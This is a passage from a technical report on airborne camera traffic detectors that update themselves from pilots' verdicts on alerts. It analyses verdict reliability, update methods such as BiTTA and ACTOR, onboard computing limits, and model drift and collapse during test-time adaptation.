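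Part of the factor of eight may arise because the first group knew intercepts were coming. But an alert shows the pilot when and where to look, so a large effect is plausible. This is a reason to prefer verdicts on alerts to unprompted reports.

Even alerted pilots failed to see 9 of 66 aircraft. In five of those cases, the pilot was following a TCAS instruction to climb, and the raised nose hid the aircraft passing below. A pilot who honestly reports seeing nothing may therefore have been unable to see the other aircraft.

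### Yes-or-no answers at a desk

Lee and colleagues support their choice of yes-or-no feedback with much better figures, but those figures come from an office task. Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2010), in *Breaking the Interactive Bottleneck in Multi-Class Classification*, had 20 people label photographs in two ways. Choosing the right category out of 50 took 11.7 seconds on average, and 12.7% of the answers were wrong. Deciding whether two photographs showed the same category took 1.6 seconds, with 0.8% wrong. With 100 categories, choosing a category took 28.8 seconds, while the yes-or-no answer took 1.7.

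A pilot's task is very different. The participants had nothing to do but compare two photographs in front of them, whereas a pilot has to compare an alert, while flying, with an object that may be a speck in the sky, hidden by the nose or already gone. The speed advantage would probably also be smaller. Participants took so long to name a category because they had to search through 50 or 100 of them, while the detector in the EASA report has about five.

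BiTTA's algorithm assumes even more accurate answers than the office workers gave, because it takes its feedback from an "oracle", a source that is always right. A pilot can be wrong, and the value of a verdict depends heavily on how often that happens.

### Why a better detector makes rejections less reliable

In the invented flight, 20% of the alerts are false. The pilot correctly rejects 90% of the false alerts that he or she answers, which makes up 18% of all answers. The other 80% of alerts are real, and the pilot wrongly rejects 10% of those, another 8% of answers. A rejection is therefore right with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. In general, if p is the detector's precision and e the pilot's error rate, Bayes' rule gives

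P(false alert, given a rejection) = (1 − p)(1 − e) / [(1 − p)(1 − e) + p × e].

If the manufacturer raises the precision to 95% and the pilot judges as well as before, a rejection is right with probability 0.045/0.14, or about 32%. So few false alerts remain that the pilot's mistaken rejections of real aircraft outnumber them. In ten flights with 60 answers, the pilot would reject about 16 of the original detector's alerts, 5 of them wrongly, and about 8 of the better detector's, nearly 6 of them wrongly.

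The balance tips when the detector's precision equals the pilot's accuracy, here 90%. Beyond that point, a system that believed every rejection would more often learn to ignore aircraft than to ignore rocks. (All this assumes honest mistakes, not deliberate false verdicts.)

A rejection is still evidence that an alert is false, whatever the detector's precision. The pilot is nine times as likely to reject a false alert as a real one, so a rejection multiplies the odds that the alert is false by nine. Those odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4 with the original detector, but only from 1:19 to 9:19 with the better one, so the better detector's alert is still more likely to be real than false. If the pilot had the office workers' error rate of 0.8%, a rejection of the better detector's alert would be right 87% of the time.

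Approvals are much more reliable. They are right 97% of the time with the original detector and 99% with the better one. But they add little information because they mostly confirm what was already likely.

The value of the answer "looked and saw nothing" depends on how visible a real aircraft would have been. In the encounter above, an alerted pilot has a 92% chance of seeing a real aircraft. If the pilot never sees traffic where there is none, this answer raises the probability of a false alert from 20% to 75%. Andrews's 1984 report puts the chance of seeing a real aircraft below 40% in some cases, such as a small aircraft approaching head-on. In those cases, the same answer raises the probability of a false alert only to 29% or less. The software has estimates of the supposed aircraft's distance, size and closing speed, so it could adjust for visibility in each alert.

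### Automation bias and distrust

The invented pilot makes the same share of mistakes on real and false alerts, but actual pilots may not. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system shows without checking it properly, would lead them to approve false alerts. ECA and IFALPA warn that over-reliance can lead pilots to neglect their own senses, and NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, reports similar concerns among experts. Neither source gives figures. The flight tests can't provide them because every encounter involved a real aircraft, so no pilot could confirm a false alert.

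Suppose a pilot biased toward trusting the system approves 30% of false alerts and rejects 5% of real ones (again invented figures). With 80% precision, this pilot's rejections are right 78% of the time, which is better than before, but fewer false alerts get rejected. If a pilot approved every alert, the approvals would give no information about which alerts were real.

Many false alarms could have the opposite effect. If an annoyed pilot rejects 20% of real alerts and approves only 5% of false ones, rejections are right 54% of the time. The designer therefore needs separate error rates for real and false alerts. Both may change as the detector changes. A pilot who has seen no false alert for months will probably check less carefully, and the estimate of that pilot's reliability would then be out of date.

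### Missed aircraft and unanswered alerts

Verdicts on alerts reveal hardly anything about recall, so measuring it would require pilots to report missed aircraft unprompted. The hypothetical detector misses about 0.84 aircraft per flight. If the pilot sees 56% of these without an alert, as in Andrews's tests, and reports 30% of those, the system receives about one report every seven flights, or an average of 1.4 in ten flights. If recall fell from 95% to 90%, the ten-flight average would rise to 2.8, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

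Even this estimate may be too high, because conditions that hide an aircraft from the camera often hide it from the pilot too. On one exceptionally clear day in the tests without alerts, the intercepting crew did not see the Bonanza by the required distance of two nautical miles on any of the three planned passes. Andrews suggests that aircraft usually stand out against the bright band of haze near the horizon, and that without it they appear against a darker sky. The lower contrast would also make them harder to detect with a camera.

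Unanswered alerts are a separate problem. The pilot in the example ignores 14 of 20 alerts, and on average 2.8 of those 14 are false. If the system counted silence as approval, it would record about 18 approvals per flight, and 84% of them would be right. That is only slightly better than assuming every alert is real, which is right 80% of the time without any pilot feedback.

A pilot might not respond for many reasons. Andrews analysed the 1986 collision of a Piper light aircraft with an airliner over Cerritos, California. A pilot searching normally from the Piper would have had a 90% chance of seeing the airliner 12 seconds before impact. The airliner came from the right, but the Piper's pilot had apparently strayed off course and was probably looking left for Disneyland, a local landmark. Neither aircraft had received a traffic alert, but a pilot distracted in this way might well leave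 one unanswered.

Silence can also bias the sample of answers. Suppose the pilot finds false alerts irritating and answers 60% of the questions about them, but only 22.5% of the questions about real ones. The pilot still gives 6 answers a flight, but 42% of them are now rejections, compared with 26% if the pilot were equally likely to answer about either kind. An engineer who corrected for the pilot's 10% error rate but missed this difference would estimate the precision at 60% when it is actually 80%. It is safer to record silence as missing data and note what the pilot was doing when the question appeared.

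### Checking the verdicts

A second crew member is the most obvious check. If both pilots reject an alert and their errors are independent, the odds that it is false rise by a factor of 81 instead of 9. The rejection is then right 95% of the time with the original detector and 81% with the better one. A second observer also finds more traffic. In Andrews's tests without alerts, the subjects and their safety pilots sighted 156 aircraft in total, 54 of them seen only by the safety pilot.

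But the two pilots' mistakes won't be fully independent, because both look through the same haze at the same small object, and each may be influenced by the other's answer. Their seats also give them different views. ASSURE's pilots, in the left seat, saw 8 of 11 helicopters that crossed from the left but only 4 of 11 from the right, where the nose and instrument panel blocked much of the view. A pilot in the right seat could cover that side, but would often be the only one to see the aircraft. Many light aircraft also have only one pilot on board.

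Some alerts can be checked by radio instead of by eye, because many aircraft transmit their own position through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). If a transmitted position matches an alert, the alert is almost certainly real and the pilot needn't answer. Suppose half the aircraft near the invented flight transmit. ADS-B then confirms 8 of the 16 real alerts, leaving the pilot to judge 8 real alerts and 4 false ones. When the pilot rejects one of those 12, the rejection is right 82% of the time, compared with 69% without ADS-B. With the better detector, the figure rises from 32% to 49%.

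ADS-B also reveals missed aircraft when a transmitted position passes through the camera's view without causing an alert. In the example, it would find about 0.42 misses per flight, three times as many as the pilot reports. But it would find only aircraft that transmit, and the camera is most useful for gliders and drones that may not. For the same reason, a missing signal doesn't prove an alert was false, so ADS-B can overturn a pilot's rejection of an alert but can't confirm it.

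The software could also weight each pilot's verdicts by how reliable that pilot has been. A rejection by a pilot with a 1% error rate would multiply the odds of a false alert by 99, compared with 9 for a pilot with a 10% error rate. ADS-B could help estimate these rates, because a pilot who rejects an aircraft confirmed by ADS-B has made a mistake. But the pilot in the example answers only 24 confirmed alerts in ten flights. A pilot with a 10% error rate could easily make anywhere from zero to five mistakes on those alerts, so ten flights wouldn't be enough to distinguish this pilot from one who is wrong half as often. ADS-B also can't identify false alerts, so it couldn't be used to measure a pilot's mistakes on them.

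A pilot's background is a poor substitute for a record of their past answers. Andrews found that age and hours in single-engine aircraft explained only 28% of the variation in how well individual pilots searched, and that the share of time a pilot spent looking outside had practically no correlation with it. Each pilot had only three encounters, so these scores were mostly noise, and scoring pilots on a handful of verdicts has the same problem. People on the ground can check stored verdicts against the images later, but an update during the flight has to be made before they can do so.

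### What pilots' associations would accept

ECA and IFALPA want any recording of crew actions for AI to happen during normal work, "without interfering – directly or indirectly". A strict reading would rule out any question on the display, even in cruise. An optional button would fit this condition better, but it would collect fewer answers, and those would probably be skewed toward alerts that annoyed the pilots. Inferring approval from how pilots fly would interfere least but produce the least reliable verdicts.

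The associations also demand that pilots consent collectively to each use of their data and receive compensation. They oppose using this data in criminal or administrative proceedings against individuals, and they don't want manufacturers to pool it for commercial purposes. They urge great caution with eye tracking, which they say should be voluntary. A ban on pooling would affect a manufacturer that gathers verdicts from a whole fleet more than a system that keeps them on one aircraft. But the paper also restricts the data to "the scope of the originally certified system", and a model that has changed in flight may no longer fall within that scope.

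Weighting verdicts by reliability would conflict especially strongly with these demands because it requires a record of each pilot's mistakes. The designer could delete the record after every flight, but each new estimate would then start from about six verdicts.

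## Turning verdicts into a model update

After the aircraft stores a verdict with the images it refers to, software can use the verdict to change the system. The mildest method changes one number outside the neural network, and the most invasive changes every parameter inside it. Methods in between correct the confidence scores, keep a memory of judged cases or retrain only a few layers. The more invasive methods can teach the system to distinguish a rock from a glider, which the mild ones can't, but their effect on how the system recognizes other objects is much harder to predict.

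### Moving the alert threshold

Suppose the invented detector shows an alert when an object scores at least 0.50. A simple rule would raise this threshold slightly after each rejection and lower it slightly after each approval. The pilot approves about 4.4 alerts per flight and rejects only 1.6, so with equal steps the threshold would fall until half of all alerts were false. To hold precision at 80%, a rejection has to raise the threshold 2.8 times as far as an approval lowers it.

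This ratio is right only if the designer knows how often the pilot makes mistakes. If the pilot gets 20% of verdicts wrong instead of 10%, the same rule keeps raising the threshold until precision reaches 90%. The display would then show fewer false detections, but the detector would miss more aircraft.

The threshold also treats all objects alike, so suppressing a rock that scores 0.70 removes every real aircraft with a lower score too.

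### Recalibrating confidence

A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so that 70% of the objects scored 0.70 are real aircraft. Over unfamiliar ground, the true share might be only 50%. Engineers usually correct this on the scale of log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score. A score of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. The correction is

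new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

The factor a makes all scores more or less extreme. With a threshold of 0.50, it does not change which objects cause an alert, because positive log-odds stay positive. The shift b moves all scores in the same direction, which has the same effect on alerts as moving the threshold.

Estimating a and b well takes many verdicts. Collecting 30 in each of ten score bands would take 300 verdicts, and the hypothetical pilot would need 50 flights to give that many.

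### One wrong rejection, step by step

The shift b is an example of a bias, a number that the network adds whatever the image shows. Suppose the software updates this shared bias after every verdict by the rule

new b = b + η × R × (1 − s),

where R is +1 for an approval and −1 for a rejection, and η is the step size, here 0.5.

A real aircraft scores 0.70, but the pilot can't see it through the haze and wrongly rejects the alert. The bias changes by 0.5 × (−1) × 0.30 = −0.15. The aircraft's log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.70 and its score falls to 0.67, which would still cause an alert. But a second real aircraft that would have scored 0.52 now has log-odds of −0.07 instead of 0.08, so its score is 0.48, below the threshold of 0.50. The wrong verdict has suppressed the alert for an aircraft that the pilot was never asked about, just as raising the threshold to 0.54 would have done.

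Because of the factor (1 − s), repeated approvals have less and less effect as the score approaches 1, whereas repeated rejections have more and more effect as the score falls. If the software applies the wrong rejection three times, the log-odds fall by 0.15, then 0.17, then 0.19. After the third, every object that originally scored below 0.62 has disappeared from the display.

### Remembering judged cases

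A memory stores judged cases alongside the network, which stays unchanged. When a new object closely resembles the stored cases, the software corrects the network's output.

*Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory of this kind called ACTOR. A vision-language model turns images and short descriptions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the description whose embedding is closest to the image's. ACTOR uses the same embeddings to find earlier images that resemble a new one.

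If the model is confident about an image, ACTOR keeps its answer. Otherwise it looks up the two most similar images that a person has labelled. It adopts their label only if the two agree and their average similarity to the new image is at least 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. If they fail this check, it requests a label from a person, for up to 10% of all images. (Once that budget runs out, it applies a looser check.)

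The model answers before it receives the label it requested, so the label enters the memory only for use on later images. This matches the cockpit, where the pilot judges an alert that has already appeared. Bang and colleagues also delayed the labels by up to 1,000 images. This made little difference on a set of 50,000 images, but reduced accuracy from 46% to 42% on a set of about 2,000. A minute's delay in the pilot's verdict would matter little early in a two-hour flight, but a verdict given just before landing comes too late to help on that flight.

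Across ten image collections, ACTOR raised the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, from 61.9% to 70.7%, while adding less than a millisecond per image. On a wider set of 15 collections, it was about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than each of two methods that trained on the same labels. When labels are few, looking up labeled cases may therefore work better than training on them.

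When the software used only a majority vote of the five most similar images, 13.7% of its corrections turned a right answer into a wrong one. Adding both the agreement and closeness checks reduced this to 5.3%. The agreement check alone reduced it only to 12.0%, and the closeness check alone to 13.6%.

For a traffic detector, "incorrect" is as good as a full label if the only question is whether there is an aircraft. Suppose again that the four false alerts in the invented flight come from similar rocks. If one rejection is enough to suppress later rocks, the memory saves 1.3 false alerts per flight on average. If it takes two, the saving falls to 0.25. But with four similar gliders in place of the rocks, the one-rejection rule would wrongly suppress 0.18 gliders on average, and the two-rejection rule only 0.004. Asking for a second rejection thus costs four fifths of the benefit and removes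 98% of the harm. (These figures ignore approvals, which would protect the gliders further.)

Bang and colleagues tested whole photographs with true labels. Nobody seems to have shown that embeddings can separate a rock from a glider when each is 14 pixels wide.

### Retraining the last layer or the normalisation layers

The last layer of a network multiplies each feature of an object by a weight and adds up the results. The features are numbers that earlier layers have worked out, and they might reflect a long wing or a hard edge. If the software applies the update rule to these weights instead of the shared bias, the effect on a second object depends on how similar the two are:

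change in log-odds of object 2 = η × R × (1 − s₁) × (φ₁ · φ₂).

Here s₁ is the score of the judged object, and φ₁ · φ₂ measures how similar the two objects' features are. If each feature vector has length 1, the product is 1 for objects with identical features and 0 for objects with nothing in common. In the example, the aircraft that scored 0.52 is still detected after the wrong rejection if its similarity to the rejected one is below 0.53. Updating the last layer could therefore suppress detections of rocks without suppressing those of gliders. But when the pilot wrongly rejects a glider, the update lowers the scores of other gliders most.

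Normalisation layers keep the outputs of other layers in a standard range by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. The averages from training may not fit unfamiliar conditions, but the software can recompute them from new images without any verdict. Lee and colleagues report that this alone raised accuracy from 57.2% to 78.4% on CIFAR10-C, a collection of small photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other disturbances.

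Recomputing the averages works only if the new images are varied. Accuracy was 26.6% when images of the same category arrived in long runs, far worse than with no adaptation, and 27.8% when the averages were recomputed from one image at a time. An aircraft camera produces long runs of nearly identical sky, so a designer would have to gather images from different parts of the flight before recomputing the averages.

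### Updating all parameters with BiTTA

BiTTA, a method by Lee and colleagues, changes every parameter in the network. It processes images in batches of 64 and collects three verdicts on uncertain images from each batch.

BiTTA treats classification as reinforcement learning. The network's label y for an image x counts as an action, and π(y|x), the probability it gives that label, as its policy. The aim is to find parameters θ that maximise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]. A verdict isn't a smooth function of the parameters, so the software can't differentiate it as it would an ordinary loss. Instead, it uses the policy-gradient formula

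∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x)].

Changing the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y|x) makes the label more probable. The software changes them in that direction if the reward is +1 and in the opposite direction if it is −1. For a single shared bias and two possible answers, this gives the rule in the one-step example.

BiTTA estimates π with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs each image through the network four times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and averages the results. On CIFAR10-C, these averages differed from the true accuracy by a mean of 0.062, compared with 0.100 for the ordinary scores.

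For the three least certain images in the batch, a person's verdict sets the reward to +1 or −1. For the rest, BiTTA compares the label from one ordinary run with the most probable label under dropout. If they agree, it counts the image as confident and gives a reward of 1. If they disagree, the reward is 0 and the image has no effect, because the model turned out to be right on such images too often to penalise them.

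Verdicts are scarce, so BiTTA keeps them in two memories, C for labels judged correct and I for labels judged incorrect. Each holds up to 64 images, and new ones displace the oldest. With S as the set of confident images in the current batch, the combined loss is

L = α × mean over C of [−log π(y|x)] + α × mean over I of [log π(y|x)] + β × mean over S of [−log π(y|x)].

Lowering L makes the approved and confident labels more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The weights α and β balance verdicts against the network's own confident answers. Lee and colleagues list α as 2 and β as 1 in their settings, but give both as 1 elsewhere in the paper. After each batch, BiTTA updates the normalisation averages and then usually makes three passes of gradient descent. A single pass was almost as accurate on CIFAR10-C (87.1%, compared with 87.2% for three).

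In a cockpit, the first rejection would carry the full weight α however many approvals there were, because the loss uses the mean of each memory. Later, at 1.6 rejections per flight, an image would stay in the rejection memory for about 41 flights. Since 31% of the invented pilot's rejections are wrong, a full rejection memory would contain about 20 images of real aircraft, and every update would make the network less likely to recognise them.

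### What the BiTTA tests found

Lee and colleagues compared BiTTA with the unadapted network, seven methods that normally adapt without labels, and SimATTA, which normally asks people for full labels. For a fair comparison, they modified the rival adaptation methods to learn from the same number of verdicts as BiTTA. The main tests used CIFAR10-C, the similar collections CIFAR100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C, and PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object.

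| Test (accuracy in %) | No adaptation | Best rival with verdicts | BiTTA | SimATTA with full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 57.2 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR100-C | 33.2 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 55.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 21.5 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 33.3 |
| PACS, one style after another | 43.4 | 64.3 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| PACS, styles mixed | 42.8 | 69.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 13.3 percentage points appears to be an average over all the baselines, including some that collapsed during the test. BiTTA beat the best baseline by 1.0 to 3.4 points on the three corrupted-image datasets. On PACS, it beat the best baseline by about 11 points when the styles came one after another and by 3.0 when they were mixed. SimATTA did better than BiTTA on PACS when given full labels, and the difference was clear when the styles were mixed.

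Verdicts explain only part of the improvement. On CIFAR10-C, BiTTA reached 82.6% accuracy using only its high-confidence images, and 58.9% using only verdicts. Using both raised accuracy to 87.2%, 4.6 points higher than with high-confidence images alone. The test used about 7,000 verdicts on 150,000 images. The hypothetical pilot would need almost 1,200 flights to give that many verdicts.

Lee and colleagues tested wrong feedback by flipping some verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" and vice versa. BiTTA still did better than SimATTA, which they attribute to the many confident images that don't depend on the verdicts. BiTTA also performed well when verdicts arrived late or when people skipped some batches. But the paper shows these results as curves without exact figures and leaves methods designed for wrong feedback to future research.

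BiTTA took 4.2 seconds per batch on a desktop graphics card, compared with 0.18 seconds for the unadapted network. It used 8.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 2.1, though splitting the batch into smaller parts reduced this to 2.8.

### From photographs to a traffic detector

CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and Tiny-ImageNet images are 64 by 64. On ImageNet-C, which has photographs of more ordinary size, BiTTA beat the best rival by 0.6 points. The verdicts in the main tests were also always correct. More importantly, BiTTA classifies pictures that each contain one object, whereas a traffic detector has to find small objects in a picture that is nearly all sky.

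A verdict also applies to a whole track, which may combine ten detections, only some of them correct. The software could apply the verdict to all ten, but because they show the same object, they provide far less evidence than ten separate verdicts. If the tracker caused the false alert by joining unrelated detections, retraining the network would be the wrong remedy. If the detector missed an aircraft, it produced no label y to reward or penalise.

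A rejection also doesn't tell the network which category to prefer instead. For example, the box from the EASA report scores 0.4 for fixed-wing and 0.2 for no object, with the rest divided among three other categories. If the pilot rejects "fixed-wing" and the software applies the policy-gradient rule directly to the five scores with a step size of 0.5, fixed-wing falls to 0.31 and no object rises only to 0.23. Most of what fixed-wing loses goes to the other three categories. If the designers apply the threshold to the combined score for every category except "no object", that score falls from 0.80 to 0.77, and the false alert stays.

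*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about yes-or-no judgements in general. It also lists methods that learn from doctors' corrections of medical images or from a user's clicks and scribbles. A pilot could give similar corrections by touching "bird" or "nothing there" on the display. If that isn't possible, the designer could define the question as "aircraft or no aircraft", so that every rejection raises the score for "no object".

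### Asking for full labels

Active test-time adaptation methods adapt a model during use and have a person label selected inputs. In most of these methods, the person supplies the correct category, so the software can use ordinary training. The loss for a labelled image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct category. The software often adds a term that makes the network more certain about unlabelled images. SimATTA groups similar images and has a person label representative ones. It also treats the network's most confident predictions as labels.

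A person's labels are wasted if the network was already right. To avoid this, *CPATTA* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. The set must contain the correct category with a chosen probability, say 80%, so the less certain the network is, the more categories the set needs. CPATTA sends the images with the least certain predictions to a person and accepts the original network's most certain answers as labels. It then updates the network in two stages, first with the person's labels and then, at a separate learning rate, with the network's own. With up to 300 labels, it reached 75.3% accuracy on PACS, compared with 66.0% for SimATTA.

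*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) focuses on when to ask for a label. The method requests at most one label for every two batches of 64 images. It picks batches in which the network is confident about many images, on the theory that a correction works best while the network is otherwise reliable. It then chooses the image whose prediction has drifted furthest from a running average of earlier versions of the network. On ImageNet-K, a shifted version of a standard photo collection, its error rate was 57.2%, compared with 58.2% for SimATTA, which used six times as many labels (three per batch). Even so, one label per 128 images is far more than a pilot could give if every camera frame counted as an image.

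These comparisons are less exact than they look. Lee and colleagues report 75.8% for SimATTA with full labels on PACS, while Shi and colleagues report 66.0% for the same method and type of network. The papers use different label limits and average results differently, and the gap of nearly ten points suggests that details of the setup matter as much as the choice of method.

Some methods differ mainly in when they update. *TAPS* (2025) decides for each image as it arrives whether to request a label, and then makes a single gradient step. SimATTA first collects images in a buffer and selects from them later. *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026), which trains a simulated agent to follow a route, waits until the agent has finished the whole route. It then asks of selected actions whether they helped, and updates the agent before the next route. In the cockpit, where the question should wait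 until the other aircraft has passed anyway, this would also prevent the detector from changing in the middle of an encounter. (In the tests, the simulator gave the answers by checking whether each step had shortened the distance to the goal.)

### Learning on board a drone

Small drones have already retrained perception models in the field. *Training on the Fly* (Cereda, Giusti and Palossi, 2024) describes one, about ten centimetres across, that follows a person. Its network has 304,000 parameters and estimates the person's position from greyscale images of 160 by 96 pixels.

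The drone compared changes in its estimates of a person's position with its own measured movement, so no one had to label the images. If the drone moves half a metre to the left and the person stands still, the estimated position should shift by the same amount. Training on this comparison reduced the network's error by up to 30%, while training on true labels reduced it by up to 56%. In a difficult environment, the original network failed to follow the person, but the retrained networks completed 92 to 100% of the route.

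Cereda and colleagues also calculated what it costs to update different parts of the network.

| Part updated | Parameters | Memory per image (kilobytes) | Operations per image and step (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 304,400 | 2,074 | 53.1 |
| Normalisation layers | 1,000 | 604 | 38.8 |
| Biases in all layers | 500 | 18 | 38.7 |
| Last layer | 7,700 | 32 | 0.02 |

An ordinary forward run takes 14.3 million operations, and a full update step takes 3.7 times as many. Although the normalisation layers contain only 0.3% of the parameters, updating them alone saves little computation. Some of them are near the start of the network, and backpropagation has to go through all later layers to reach them. Updating only the last layer takes almost no computation because the drone can store the features from the original forward run and reuse them.

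Training for five passes over 512 images took half a second on the newer of two chips and needed 1 megabyte of memory. These figures probably apply to training the last layer alone, since storing features for 512 images at 1.9 kilobytes each takes 1 megabyte. Updating all layers with the same images and number of passes would take at least 77 seconds at the chip's peak speed. *On-device Self-supervised Learning of Visual Perception Tasks aboard Hardware-limited Nano-quadrotors* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with the same type of chip, in which the drone trained for 22 seconds at the start of its mission.

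### What backpropagation requires of avionics

The drone results suggest that processing speed needn't prevent learning in an aircraft. The traffic detector runs its network on 54 tiles for every camera image. If an update step again takes 3.7 times as much computation as a forward run, one step on ten stored tiles takes as much as 37 forward runs, which is less than a single camera image needs. But a BiTTA update with full memories, using about 190 images, four dropout runs and three passes, would take as much computation as 155 camera images. A computer that could just manage one image a second would need over two and a half minutes, during which it couldn't look for traffic.

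Memory may be a tighter limit. During a forward run, the computer can discard a layer's output once the next layer has used it. Backpropagation needs these outputs again, so the computer has to keep them all. On the drone, they took up 870 kilobytes for a 15-kilobyte image. A tile has 17 times as many pixels, so even this small network would need about 15 megabytes per tile, and a traffic detector's network is probably much larger.

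Chips built for forward runs may also be too imprecise for training. Many store parameters as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. If these cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are 0.008 apart, and an update of 0.001 is lost in rounding. The computer therefore has to keep a more precise copy for training and convert it to 8-bit integers after each update. This conversion can erase a small change or enlarge it. The older of the two drone chips had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, the usual format for training, and took 6.6 seconds to do what the newer one did in half a second.

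Safety-critical software has to finish on time even in the worst case. A forward run suits this requirement because it takes the same number of operations for every image. An update step can also take a fixed number of operations if the designers set the number of tiles and passes in advance. But if it runs alongside the detector, the two compete for memory access, and the detector may miss its deadline. The designers could give the update its own processor and memory, or reserve fixed time slots for it and show that the detector still has enough time. They would also have to let the detector finish its current image before switching to the new parameters, so that it doesn't process an image with a mix of old and new layers that haven't been trained together.

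Investigators can recalculate the parameters from stored images and verdicts only if the arithmetic gives exactly the same result each time. Parallel chips may add numbers in a different order between runs, and rounding then produces slightly different parameters. BiTTA's random dropout also varies the result unless the aircraft records the random numbers. Saving the parameters after every update would be simpler. For a network of ten million parameters at four bytes each, six updates per flight would take up 240 megabytes.

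## How updates go wrong and how to notice

An onboard computer can calculate an update as designed and still produce a worse detector. The harm depends partly on whether anyone notices. Cima and colleagues classify the failures of a traffic detector that advises a pilot. They rate a failure as minor if the detector stops working and warns the crew, because the crew can search for traffic by eye. If it stops working without a warning while another aircraft is a threat, they rate the failure as hazardous, two classes higher. They rate wrong information the same way, as minor with a warning and hazardous without one.

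### Drift in the world and drift in the model

Drift can mean that the world moves away from the training data (world drift) or that the model moves away from its approved behaviour (model drift). World drift is a distribution shift that develops during use, for example when snow falls or a new type of aircraft appears, and it affects frozen models too. Model drift happens only when the parameters change, and it can happen even if the world stays the same.

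World drift can happen without changing how anything looks. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* defines label shift as a change in how common the categories are, while each category looks the same. Suppose the aircraft in the worked example moves to a region with half the traffic. The detector still gives 4 false alerts per flight but only 8 real ones, so its precision falls from 80% to 67%, even though it recognises aircraft as well as before.

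When appearances change, errors tend to persist from one image to the next. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which may vanish in the next image, from errors in conditions that the training data hardly covered. If a detector misses an aircraft in 20% of images and the errors are independent, it misses five in a row only 0.03% of the time, and the tracker can bridge the gaps. But if the cause is a white glider against snow, all five images have the same problem.

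A model can drift through updates that are each too small to notice. If each verdict lowers every object's log-odds by 0.001 on average, and there are six verdicts per flight, the total drop after 100 flights is 0.6. That would lower an aircraft's score from 0.64 to 0.49, which is enough to hide it.

World drift and model drift can both cause the pilot to reject more alerts, but world drift is a reason to update the model, while model drift is a reason to undo updates.

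### Collapse during long adaptation

Labels are scarce once a model is in use, so many adaptation methods learn mostly from the network's own answers. Tent, on which many later methods build, adjusts the normalisation layers to reduce the network's uncertainty, measured by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the network gives each category. With two categories, an answer given a probability of 0.60 has an entropy of 0.67 and one given 0.90 has an entropy of 0.33, whether the answer is right or wrong. Tent therefore reinforces wrong answers too, and the changed parameters affect the next images. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes how early errors spread and compound. A traffic detector that answered "no object" with certainty for every tile would detect nothing, but its entropy would be zero, the best possible value.

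In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) defined collapse as accuracy below that of the original, unadapted network. They suspected that existing tests were too short to reveal it, so they built one with runs of 7.5 million photographs, ten times as long as those tests. In each run, one kind of image corruption gradually replaces another, much as fog turns to rain, while the overall difficulty stays constant.

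| Method (accuracy in %) | Earlier test | Longer test, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA, which learns from an averaged copy of itself | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA, which skips uncertain and repetitive images | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA, which is ETA with a penalty for leaving the original parameters | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb, which regularly restores the original parameters | 46.5 | 38.9 |

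ETA more than doubled the original accuracy in the earlier test but was almost useless in the longer one. EATA kept working with this network, but with a vision transformer, another type of network, it reached only 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. RDumb's success suggests that accumulated changes cause the damage, since adapting for a short time helped.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a common safeguard, in which a second network (the teacher) supplies the labels. The teacher is a slowly moving average of the network being trained (the student). On a standard sequence of corrupted photographs, this method raised accuracy from 18.0% to 27.3%. Over 20 repeats of the sequence, average accuracy fell to 7.9%, compared with 31.3% when the teacher never changed.

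The formula for the average explains why. After n updates, the teacher's parameters are

βⁿ × original + (1 − β) × Σ βⁿ⁻ⁱ × student after update i,

where β is usually 0.999. The original's share, βⁿ, shrinks with every update, and the student's errors take its place. The teacher then gives worse labels, which cause more errors in the student. In an aircraft that updated its model once a second, the original's share would fall to half in under 12 minutes and to less than 0.1% by the end of a two-hour flight. A slower teacher, with β at 0.9999, did better than the frozen one over 20 repetitions in one test but fell well behind it over 100.

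A collapsing network usually gives the same few answers to everything. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, average the network's outputs over a batch and measure how far they concentrate on a few categories. In a difficult version of the long test, this measure correlated with accuracy at 0.88. The network's own confidence is a poorer warning sign. *BayesTTA* (2025) reports that entropy-based confidence estimates become less reliable as conditions change gradually.

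Concentration would be hard to use as a sign of collapse in a traffic detector, because even a healthy detector reports "no object" for nearly all of its 54 tiles, and for all of them when the sky is empty, just as a collapsed one would. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes test-time adaptation as established for classification but barely explored for detection, and lists avoiding collapse among the open questions. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) deals with a similar imbalance in aviation, because most blade images show no defect. It notes that existing adaptation methods for detectors mostly come from driving and other scenes with many objects to learn from.

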